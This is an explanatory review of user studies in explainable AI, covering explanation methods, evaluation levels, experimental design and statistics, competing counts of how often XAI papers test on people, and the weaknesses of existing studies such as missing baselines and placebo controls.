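# User studies in explainable AI: how rarely they are done and what they have found

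## What is an AI explanation, and what counts as testing one on people?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for making the outputs or actions of AI systems understandable to people. This aim predates today's models. Early rule-based systems could print the rules that had led to an answer. Most current systems learn from data instead, and their inner state can include millions of interacting variables, so printing it would not help a layperson.

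People want explanations for different reasons. Someone subject to an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Developers want explanations to help them catch faults. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Some organisations need explanations to comply with the law. US banks, for example, must give reasons when they refuse a loan, as Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*.

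An explanation can fail by misdescribing the model, or by describing it correctly without helping the reader understand it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system in words or pictures that a person can understand. By that definition, whether an explanation works depends partly on whether people understand it. The direct way to test this is a user study, in which people use or judge an explanation and researchers record their behaviour or opinions.

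### One loan application, explained four ways

Take an invented lender whose model adds up points: two for every £1,000 of income, minus three for every £1,000 of existing debt, plus five for every year in the current job. The lender grants the loan at 90 points. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has spent six years in her job gets 60 − 30 + 30 = 60 points, and a refusal. (Real credit models are rarely this tidy, which is why anyone needs the methods below.)

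A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose the average applicant earns £42,000, owes £5,000, has five years in the job and scores 94 points. Compared with that average, our applicant's income lowers her score by 24 points, her debt lowers it by 15, and her extra year in the job raises it by 5, which gives her 60 points (94 − 24 − 15 + 5).

SHAP produces those scores for a simple additive model like this one, with inputs that vary independently. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. In a more complicated model, the effect of one input depends on which others are already known. SHAP therefore reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. In practice, it usually has to approximate that average.

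LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the weights as the scores. In their example, a model diagnoses flu, and the explanation shows that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis while the absence of fatigue counts against it. The weighted sum approximates the model only near the original case. If the model behaves very irregularly even there, there may be no weighted sum that matches it well.

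A *saliency map* is a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image or game screen. Suppose the lender also uses an image classifier to detect forged payslips. The map might show the photographed payslip with bright colour over the printed salary. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed a version in which a pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the classifier's score a lot. Such maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also describes, uses a later stage of the network's processing and produces coarser patches that relate more closely to the predicted class.

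Either way, a heatmap shows which part of the input mattered but not why. Longo and colleagues imagine a heatmap that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as evidence for the label "young adult". The viewer still has to guess whether the whiteness or the smile mattered. Likewise, a highlight on the payslip could reflect the amount or the typeface.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. Our applicant, for example, would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The two income figures come from Wachter and colleagues, whose ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They point out that several counterfactuals can be true at once. Here, paying off the whole £10,000 debt would also bring her to exactly 90 points. Which is more useful depends on her circumstances, not on the model. The feature attribution shows neither route,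 because it measures her distance from the average applicant rather than from the 90-point line.

Counterfactuals can also be hard to understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law, used a credit case in which the decision would change if the value for "checking_account" rose from at most 0.16 to above 0.50. An applicant who thinks in pounds would learn little from these numbers.

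An *example-based explanation* shows similar cases and their outcomes. The lender might tell our applicant about a past borrower who earned £31,000, owed £9,000, had five years in her job and fell behind on repayments. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations of this kind for loans, car insurance and other decisions, and interviewed people about them. Some participants objected to the whole idea, saying that one person's bad outcome did not mean the next person would have one.

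### When the AI acts step by step

A loan model gives one output, but other AI systems act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. Researchers call such a system an *agent*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and its *reward* is the score it is trained to maximise.

The beginner's tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) uses a very small game. A robot stands on a row of nine cells and can step left or right. It loses 1 point for each step onto an ordinary cell and gains 5 for reaching the goal cell. From two cells away, walking straight to the goal yields −1 + 5 = 4 points. If the robot first steps the wrong way, it gets −3 + 5 = 2. A good policy is a short table: if the goal is to the right, go right; if it is to the left, go left.

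Here the table is the only explanation anyone needs. As Lundberg and Lee remark, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An agent that plays from a full game screen has no such table. Unlike the loan model, it can also take an action that loses points now but leads to a gain many moves later. An explanation of a single move may therefore have to cover the moves that follow, and researchers can test it by asking people to predict what the agent will do next.

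### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, according to how close they come to actual use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* has real users do the real task. The lender's loan officers would decide applications using the explanations, and the researcher might count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. A shortened version of the task is acceptable, since experts' time is scarce. As a demanding benchmark, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to measure how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

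*Human-grounded evaluation* tests explanations on people but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Another common task is *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what the AI will output or do. For our applicant, the correct prediction is "refused", even if she would have repaid in full, because the task tests whether people can predict the model's decision.

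In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers containing user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) warn that even slight differences between a simplified task and the real one may invalidate the findings.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation*, or functional evaluation for short, uses computation alone. A program might count the inputs an explanation mentions or measure the depth of a decision tree, and give smaller values better scores. This is cheap and quick, and most papers do not go beyond it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Without that earlier evidence, a short explanation can score well even if nobody understands it.

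### Designing the comparison

Only some user studies are experiments. Asking ten loan officers whether they like a heatmap is a user study, and may be useful, but it cannot show that the heatmap improved anything. A *controlled experiment* compares conditions that differ only in the explanation, and researchers randomize which condition each participant gets, or the order in which each participant sees them. If participants chose for themselves, the more numerate ones might all pick the version with the bar chart and do better because of their numeracy rather than the chart. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly across conditions on average.

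In a *between-subject* design, each person sees one condition. Rong and colleagues found this design in just over 55% of the studies they reviewed. About 30% were *within-subject*, where each person sees every condition, and about 15% mixed the two. Within-subject designs need fewer people, which helps when participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are. But people learn as they go, so what they saw earlier affects how they do later.

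Whether each participant sees one style of explanation or several can change a study's result. Binns and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to five groups of 65. Four groups each saw refusals and other unwelcome decisions explained in a single style, and the fifth saw no explanations. Ratings of the decisions' fairness and appropriateness hardly differed between styles. Another 65 people saw several refusals of the same person side by side, each explained in a different style. Their ratings did differ between styles, and example-based explanations tended to get the lowest. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one style get used to it and attend to the case instead, while a direct comparison makes the differences stand out. The first, between-subject result looks like the better guide to how an applicant who gets one letter from one lender would react.

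What the explanation is compared with matters just as much. Suppose people who judge loan applications without help get 60% right, those who see a model's advice get 70%, and those who see the advice with an explanation get 75%. The third group beats the first by 15 points, but 10 of those came from the advice. To find out what the explanation added, a researcher needs the *AI-only condition*, the group that sees the advice without an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools results from many experiments and keeps the two comparisons separate for this reason.

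Some studies have neither baseline and only compare explanations with each other. Rong and colleagues object that one explanation will always come out ahead, even if none of them helps. As a further safeguard, a study can include a *placebo explanation*, which contains no real information. If people do as well with the placebo as with a real explanation, any benefit came from merely being shown an explanation.

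### Reading the results

Suppose the groups that averaged 70% and 75% each had 50 people, and that individual scores in each group had a standard deviation of 10 points. Is the 5-point gap real, or did the luckier people happen to land in one group?

The *p-value* here is about 0.014. If explanations made no difference and the calculation's other assumptions held, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would turn up in about 1.4% of such experiments. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

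The calculation behind a p-value of 0.014 assumes that the explanation has no effect, so it cannot also give the probability that this is true. For this reason, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject reading 0.014 as a 1.4% chance that the explanation is useless. A low p-value can also come from a broken study protocol, or from researchers who ran many analyses and reported the one that worked. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

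The *95% confidence interval* in the example runs from about 1 to 9 points. Those are the effect sizes that fit the data best, given the assumptions. If researchers ran many sound experiments and calculated an interval this way for each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval is often more informative than the p-value. With only ten people per group, the same 5-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.28 and an interval from roughly −4 to 14 points. That result is "not significant", but the explanation could still help a lot or do some harm, so it would be wrong to report that it had no effect.

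Studies measure different things, from percentages to game scores, so comparing their results requires a common unit. The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, here 5 / 10 = 0.5. Haag, who uses a version with a correction for small samples, describes an effect of about that size as moderate. But the SMD depends on the spread as well as the improvement, so the same 5-point improvement would have given an SMD of 0.25 if individual scores had spread by 20 points instead of 10.

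## How many papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people?

By most counts, between a fifth and a third of papers on ways of explaining AI include a user study, but the count that covered the most papers found 0.7%. The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different kinds of papers and partly because they searched in different ways.

### Counts from samples of papers

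Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made an early count in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. The title borrows from a book by Alan Cooper, who argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. Miller and colleagues suspected AI researchers of doing the same with explanations. They checked the 23 works on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which the organisers had compiled from the community's suggestions. They set aside one survey of cognitive science and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the other 14, including the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME, used data from human behavioural studies in their evaluation.

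*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) wrongly reports that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing and that all 23 came from the workshop itself. The paper-by-paper results in Miller and colleagues' appendix show the four papers with empirical testing, plus a fifth among the off-topic works. The mistake may have arisen from their summary, which is more negative than their table and says that serious behavioural experiments were not happening. Even with the correct count, 14 papers are too few for a reliable percentage, and Miller and colleagues called the exercise a light scan.

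Three later surveys cover explainable reinforcement learning, which deals with agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, selected 20 papers from 520 search results and added five found through citations. Seventeen of the 25 had no user test. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, chose 49 papers as a representative sample of 92 candidates, and 12 of the 49 had a user study. The largest survey, by Saulières (2026), has the same title and covers work up to 2024. Of its 238 papers on the subject, 55 tested the proposed method in a user study.

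Some papers probably appear in more than one of these three counts, because Saulières started from the papers in 12 earlier surveys, including Wells and Bednarz's. Still, a sample almost ten times the size of Wells and Bednarz's gives a lower share, 23% against 32%, so the small early samples do not seem to have overstated the shortage.

User studies were similarly uncommon in research on counterfactual explanations by 2021. Of 117 papers on these explanations, 36 included a user study. Researchers had compared only 7 of 100 proposed methods with another method in tests with users.

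The most informative of these counts covers 12 leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2020. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers at these conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", then checked the results by hand and kept the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. Of these, 22% had a user study. Only 23% of those studies had participants who were experts in the relevant field, which is about 5% of all 312 papers. The true figures may be slightly higher, because Nauta and colleagues did not look in appendices.

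A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, printing a few explanations and leaving readers to judge whether they looked sensible. Between 2016 and 2020, that practice became less common and numerical evaluation became slightly more common, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

### Where the 0.7% comes from

Suh and colleagues wanted a figure for the whole field rather than a sample. They work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh had expected about 40% of papers to include human validation, or 30% on a pessimistic guess. The count went as follows:

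1. With a professional librarian, the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for English-language papers on explainable AI. A paper qualified if its title or abstract contained "XAI", or had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". Leaving out reviews, this gave 18,254 papers, about a quarter of them preprints.
2. They kept only papers whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or a similar word just before a term such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253.
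3. Three people with a background in explainable AI scored each of the 253. They discarded 16 as off topic, mostly overviews and philosophical arguments, which left 237.
4. Of the 237, 128 had tested their method on people in some way and 109 had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. Dividing it by 237 gives 54%.

The first percentage, 0.7%, counts all 18,001 papers removed in the second step as having no user study, although nobody read them to check. It is therefore a minimum for this collection, and the true figure depends on how many papers with user studies the filter removed.

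Suh and colleagues looked for empirical validation only in papers that explicitly mention humans, and all 128 validated papers came from that group. The study therefore contains no information about validation in the other papers, though they sometimes write as if it did. They state that for every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide empirical validation, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account includes a similar statement.

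### Why the figures are so far apart

| Survey | Papers counted | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 on-topic works with something to evaluate | 4 | 29% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 8 | 32% |
| Milani and colleagues | 49 on reinforcement learning | 12 | 24% |
| Saulières | 238 on reinforcement learning | 55 | 23% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from 12 conferences | about 69 | 22% |
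| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainable-AI keywords | 128 | 0.7% |

Part of the gap arises because the surveys counted different kinds of papers, as the "papers counted" column shows. Most of the smaller surveys chose papers that propose ways to explain an AI system, so it is reasonable to ask whether those papers tested their proposals. Suh and colleagues counted any paper that matched their keywords. If a hospital team trains a model to predict readmissions, runs SHAP on it and mentions "explainable AI" in the abstract, its paper would be among the 18,254, although it has no new explanation method to test. Nauta and colleagues removed 49 of their 361 papers for similar reasons. The proportion of such papers is probably higher in a general database than at conferences that reward new methods.

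Suh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that some scientists use explanations to discover how a physical or biological system works, and that experts can check such discoveries directly. They believe these cases are a small minority but did not count them. When they reduced the total by the share of off-topic papers found among the 253, the result was still about 0.7%, but this adjusts only for the kinds of paper they had classed as off topic, such as overviews.

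The filter in the second step matters more. A paper passed only if its title or abstract mentioned its human test in one of the expected phrases. Many papers on a new algorithm devote the abstract to the algorithm and mention the user study only later. The search string, as Suh and colleagues print it, also includes neither "user study" nor "participants". It accepts "user" followed by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". An abstract containing "a user study with 60 participants" would fail unless another phrase matched.

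That is a serious omission, since "user study" is the standard name for what they were looking for. Rong and colleagues did search for that term, and collected their 97 papers from just nine conferences over five years.

Other reviews also suggest that Suh and colleagues missed many papers with user studies. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 such papers, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, and judged most of the studies to be weak. Specialised reviews of a single area come close to Suh and colleagues' total of 128. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 100. The 55 papers in Saulières's survey would make up 43% of that total, although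 reinforcement learning is a small part of the field.

If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams searched separately and their collections may not fully overlap, but it suggests that "fewer than 1%" is too low.

Suh and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They concede that the boundaries are hard to draw precisely, but reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human tests, the true share would be only 7%. The arithmetic is right, and the 607 papers fall well within that margin. The reply therefore supports the broader conclusion that the great majority of papers using the language of explainable AI report no test on people, but it does not support the number in the title.

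About one in five is the better estimate of how often researchers test a *new explanation method* on people. The rate for the whole field may be lower, since this figure comes from leading conferences, where standards are presumably higher than average.

Some of the 109 papers that passed the filter but had no human test may have claimed less than Suh and colleagues' label for the filtered group, "claims about humans", implies. The filter matches phrases, and "human feedback" can also describe how developers trained a model. Some of the 109 had used data from people for training. Suh and colleagues' conclusion that nearly half of the papers claiming human explainability never test the claim therefore also deserves some caution.

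### Why authors skip the test

User studies are rare partly for practical reasons. An explanation meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists should be tested on people in those jobs, preferably ones who did not help build the tool, and they are hard to recruit. User studies are also slow. Nauta and colleagues quote researchers who point out that small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people.

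A related objection is that any group of participants will be biased or unrepresentative. Longo and colleagues list this among the limitations of human studies, along with poor reproducibility and inappropriate statistics. Suh and colleagues answer that the same is true of the datasets used to measure a model's accuracy, such as the photo collection ImageNet, yet researchers still measure accuracy. This is a good answer on bias but a less convincing one on cost, because thousands of teams can reuse ImageNet, while each new explanation needs new participants.

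There are also principled reasons to delay user studies. Greenberg and Buxton, two researchers on human-computer interaction whom Nauta and colleagues cite, warn that testing a design on users too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. Even Miller and colleagues do not ask for a behavioural experiment in every paper, and they accept evaluation without people for methods at an early stage. Suh and colleagues are stricter, comparing explainable AI to medicine, where no company would distribute a new drug without clinical trials. The comparison fits a product better than a first paper, since drug researchers publish many laboratory results before any trial begins. But they do not claim at that stage that the drug works in patients, which would be like calling a method understandable to users on the basis of a few sample outputs.

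Few papers focus on existing methods, which also makes it less likely that someone else will later run a user study that was put off. At the conferences that Nauta and colleagues examined, 312 of the 361 relevant papers introduced a new method. The other 49 only applied or evaluated existing ones, although their number was growing by 2019 and 2020.

Many authors believe that their method needs no test because it is *explainable by design*. Suh and colleagues found this argument among the 109 papers, and Nauta and colleagues also encountered it. It may be especially common in reinforcement learning, where Saulières lists 88 works that give an agent's policy a readable form, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation. In some, the agent learns the readable policy directly, and in others the readable policy imitates an opaque one.

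But a model's readability depends on its size. The lender in the previous section scored applicants with three simple rules, which almost anyone can follow. With 300 rules, each one would still be simple, but few people could work out why an applicant had failed. Lipton, a critic of loose talk about interpretability whom Nauta and colleagues cite, argues that transparent models in general stop being interpretable once they exceed what a person can hold in mind. A user study can find out whether a given model is too large for people to follow.

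Some researchers assume an explanation is clear because it seems clear to them. Suh and colleagues found many papers that treated a method as obviously understandable because it produced short texts or used ordinary language. They note that a short text in one's own language can still be baffling. Longo and colleagues describe the same habit with heatmaps. A researcher interprets the bright patches in a plausible way and takes that interpretation as proof that the heatmap explains something. But the interpretation draws on an expert's intuition, which a layperson may not share.

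Experts can make this mistake too. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work, co-written by one of their team, in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped to create. If a researcher consults two specialists while designing an explanation and then asks the same two whether it is clear, their answers are weak evidence that anyone else would understand it.

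Other papers among the 109 compared their explanations with annotations that people had made beforehand, instead of testing them on participants. For example, a heatmap might cover the same area of an X-ray that a radiologist had circled. This match is evidence that the heatmap looks right to a radiologist, but not that a radiologist who sees it will understand the model or notice its errors.

Finally, authors can publish without a user study. If about 20% of the method papers at leading conferences had one, reviewers accepted the other 80% without one. Suh and colleagues ask reviewers to challenge claims of explainability that rest on little evidence. Such appeals have had little visible effect so far. Of the 253 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' filter, 11 cited Miller and colleagues' call for human evaluation, and 5 of those 11 contained no human evaluation.

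After Suh and colleagues presented their results, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security told them that their own fields have the same problem. A disability researcher described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds.

### Participants and questions in the 128 studies

Suh and colleagues counted a paper as validated if its authors had tried the method on people at all, and they were unimpressed by many of the studies. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not report the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether they knew the authors, which matters because colleagues have a reason to be kind. Many studies recruited college students to judge tools meant for specialists, and some of those that did recruit specialists had only two or three.

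The questions were often weak as well. Many evaluations asked some version of "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" That question has no wrong answer, so participants can say yes without having understood anything. Other evaluations asked participants to choose between the paper's explanation and a plainly worse one, with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Beating that alternative does not show that the explanation would help a doctor or a pilot notice an AI's mistake.

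## How sound are the user studies that have been done?

Pičulin and colleagues judge most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed to be weak. They found that most are hard to reproduce and lack both a discussion of limitations and a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanation. Most also used participants and settings different from those the explanation was meant for.

Pičulin and colleagues hold that explainable AI exists to meet needs in society, so its value depends on what explanations do for people. They argue that the field does not know what explanations do for people because its user studies are poor and it relies heavily on functional evaluation. They want higher methodological standards, more recognition for good user studies and less functional evaluation.

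Most of these studies are recent. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covers 220 papers with user studies, of which only five appeared before 2018 and 84 appeared in 2021. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), user studies spread faster than guidance on how to conduct them, and researchers tend to reuse questionable study designs.

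### Missing details and missing tests

The most detailed count of faults in these studies comes from medicine. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues examined 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations.

| Fault | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| No preregistration | 42 |
| No mention of what participants received | 38 |
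| Unclear whether the study took place online or in person | 29 |
| No test of statistical significance | 29 |
| Participants gave opinions but made no decision about a patient | 24 |
| Explanation tested without any alternative | 16 |

Payment and location can affect how hard participants try and whom they want to please. In one of the four papers that mentioned compensation, participants were offered co-authorship, which gave them a stake in a good result.

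The missing significance tests matter more because most of the studies had ten participants or fewer. Even so, 21 papers reported a positive effect, and 15 of those did not test whether it could be due to chance.

Babakov and colleagues also point out that papers without a significance test reported positive effects more often than papers with one, 54% (15 of 28) against 46% (6 of 13). These samples are too small to show much, since one more positive result among the 13 would have closed the gap.

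Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting data. The plan includes the hypotheses, the measures, the number of participants and the rules for excluding anyone. Rong and colleagues recommend preregistration because it makes it harder for researchers to run many analyses and report only the one that worked.

Repeating a study would be another check, but it is often impractical. Collins notes in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that most experimental papers are published without their data. He expects few replications because a second team would often have to rebuild a custom algorithm or interface first.

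### Compared with what?

Many of the medical studies that included a comparison could not isolate the effect of the explanations. In 14 papers, professionals worked both with AI that had explanations and without any AI, so an improvement could have come from the AI's advice alone. Only two papers compared AI with and without explanations.

Another ten papers compared the authors' own explanation method with an existing one. Babakov and colleagues worry most about papers that test explanations in isolation, but in their data those papers reported a positive effect only 47% of the time, against 78% for papers that compared a new method with an old one. The numbers of papers are small, but the results fit the objection by Rong and colleagues that such a comparison always has a winner. The authors also choose which existing method to compare with their own.

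Even a comparison with the AI-only condition can't show whether an explanation's content made the difference, because people may respond to being given any reason at all. The classic demonstration is a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

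In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on an app that recommended meals. They randomly assigned 30 people, all with a background in IT, to three groups of ten. Everyone had to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

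One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw what the study called real explanations, which described how the app used the mother's details to work out her calorie needs and how certain a recommendation was. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm, so even these explanations described a process that never took place. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about trust and understanding on a five-point scale.

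| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Of these, agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight of the ten people in the placebo group also agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm easier to understand, although the texts contained nothing about how it worked.

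Eiband and colleagues did not test these results statistically because the groups were so small. Fisher's exact test on the salad choices, zero against four, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The placebo also included a promise that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason explains nothing, but the promise is a claim about the salad, and the four people who chose it said they wanted the best result for her. Some of the effect may come from the promise rather than the mere presence of a reason.

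Their recommendation holds up anyway: future studies should compare explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation.

### How a useless explanation can win

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 X-rays correctly, and an AI diagnoses 80. When the doctor sees the AI's advice, she adopts it without checking in 50 cases and decides the other 50 herself. Whether she adopts the advice is unrelated to whether she or the AI is right. She therefore gets 40 of the first 50 right (80%) and 35 of the others (70%), or 75 in total.

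Suppose she is also shown a heatmap that looks impressive but contains no clue to whether the AI is right. It reassures her, so she adopts the advice in 80 cases. She gets 64 of those right and 14 of the remaining 20, or 78 in total. A placebo sentence that reassured her equally would have the same effect. An explanation in garbled English might put her off, so that she adopted the advice in only 20 cases.

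| What the doctor sees | AI answers adopted | Correct out of 100 | Lead of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0 | 70 | 8 |
| Advice with garbled explanation | 20 | 72 | 6 |
| Advice only | 50 | 75 | 3 |
| Advice with placebo | 80 | 78 | 0 |
| Advice with heatmap | 80 | 78 | – |

A paper could truthfully report any of these leads, and only the comparison with the placebo would show that the heatmap's content was useless. The doctor's score rose because she followed an AI that was more accurate than she was. With the heatmap, she made fewer mistakes of her own than with advice alone (6 instead of 15) but adopted more of the AI's (16 instead of 10). If the AI had been less accurate than she was, the same heatmap would have lowered her score.

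### Placebos do not always work

A placebo can also be the weaker baseline, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows in a chess experiment. Online participants practised on puzzles, and a computer recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group got only the move. Another got the move and a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got the move and a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Then everyone solved new puzzles without help.

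Participants scored higher on these test puzzles if they used fewer moves and less time. The average score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with placebos. Useful explanations were significantly better than placebos but not significantly better than no explanation. A study needs both baselines, because if Shymanski and colleagues had compared useful explanations only with placebos, their result would have looked more decisive than it was.

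Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to be more satisfied with a placebo than with no explanation, but they found no significant difference. One possible reason is that people were annoyed by the screen blurring whenever an explanation appeared. Another caveat is that the scores exclude 44% of the attempts at test puzzles, including unfinished attempts and those with more than ten mistakes.

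Other experiments found that bad explanations made people trust the AI less. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

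A bogus explanation contains wrong information, so it differs slightly from a placebo. Researchers can include one by accident, and Rong and colleagues found that most experiments do not thoroughly check beforehand whether the explanations describe the model correctly. If the explanations are wrong, the study may measure only a placebo effect. Checking them is a form of functional evaluation, since it needs computation and no participants. Pičulin and colleagues' call for less functional evaluation should not extend to this check.

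### Unrealistic users and tasks

Even a study with good baselines can mislead if its task is too far from real use. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment on automated driving in which explanations increased trust in a simulation but not with footage of real roads. In another experiment they describe, people trusted one kind of explanation more when predicting the AI's output, and a different kind when making decisions with its help.

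Differences like these may be one reason the results on trust are so mixed. Among the papers in Rong and colleagues' survey that compared explanations with no explanation or a placebo, about half found that explanations increased trust. The papers also measured trust differently. Some used people's ratings of a single statement, while others recorded how often people followed the AI, and people who say they trust a model do not always follow it. Rong and colleagues advise using both kinds of measure.

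*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* describes a preregistered review that selected 229 experimental papers from 26,290 records. Its preliminary results point to similar problems: trust questionnaires vary widely, experiments often recruit the general public for decisions that in practice require an expert, and few studies examine psychological traits that could distort their results. The review concludes that nobody can yet say whether explainable AI "works" in general. It also rates each study's risk of bias, which could help show whether weaker studies report larger benefits, but the preliminary results do not include those ratings.

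### Would higher standards make user studies even rarer?

The best argument against stricter standards is that they could discourage user studies. Most authors already publish without one. If reviewers reject papers with a flawed study and accept papers with none, the safest choice is to leave the study out.

*Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023) describes rigorous, realistic evaluation as important but hard, and its own user studies as time-consuming. Those studies found that popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real-world tasks they were meant for.

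A between-subject experiment needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (an SMD of 0.5) at the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing an explanation group with an AI-only group would therefore take about 128 people, and adding a placebo group would raise the total to about 192. Studies can recruit that many members of the public: between-subject studies without experts average around 350 participants in Rong and colleagues' survey. Recruiting that many radiologists is rarely feasible, and one study in the survey had five.

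Many of the faults described in this section are easy to fix. Researchers can state where a study took place and what participants received, discuss its limitations, and preregister it, all without recruiting more people. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* calls for standard reporting guidelines, which would make such details routine. Including baselines and recruiting realistic participants take more work, so it seems reasonable for those requirements to depend on what a paper claims. A study with three doctors can reveal that they misread a heatmap, and a journal should be able to publish it if it claims no more than that. But a paper that claims its heatmap improves diagnosis should have to compare the heatmap with the AI's advice alone and with a placebo.

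Researchers still have an incentive to skip the user study if they can make the same claim without one. Higher standards would therefore also have to apply to claims of usefulness in papers without a user study. Pičulin and colleagues' request for more recognition of good studies would help by making the extra work worthwhile.

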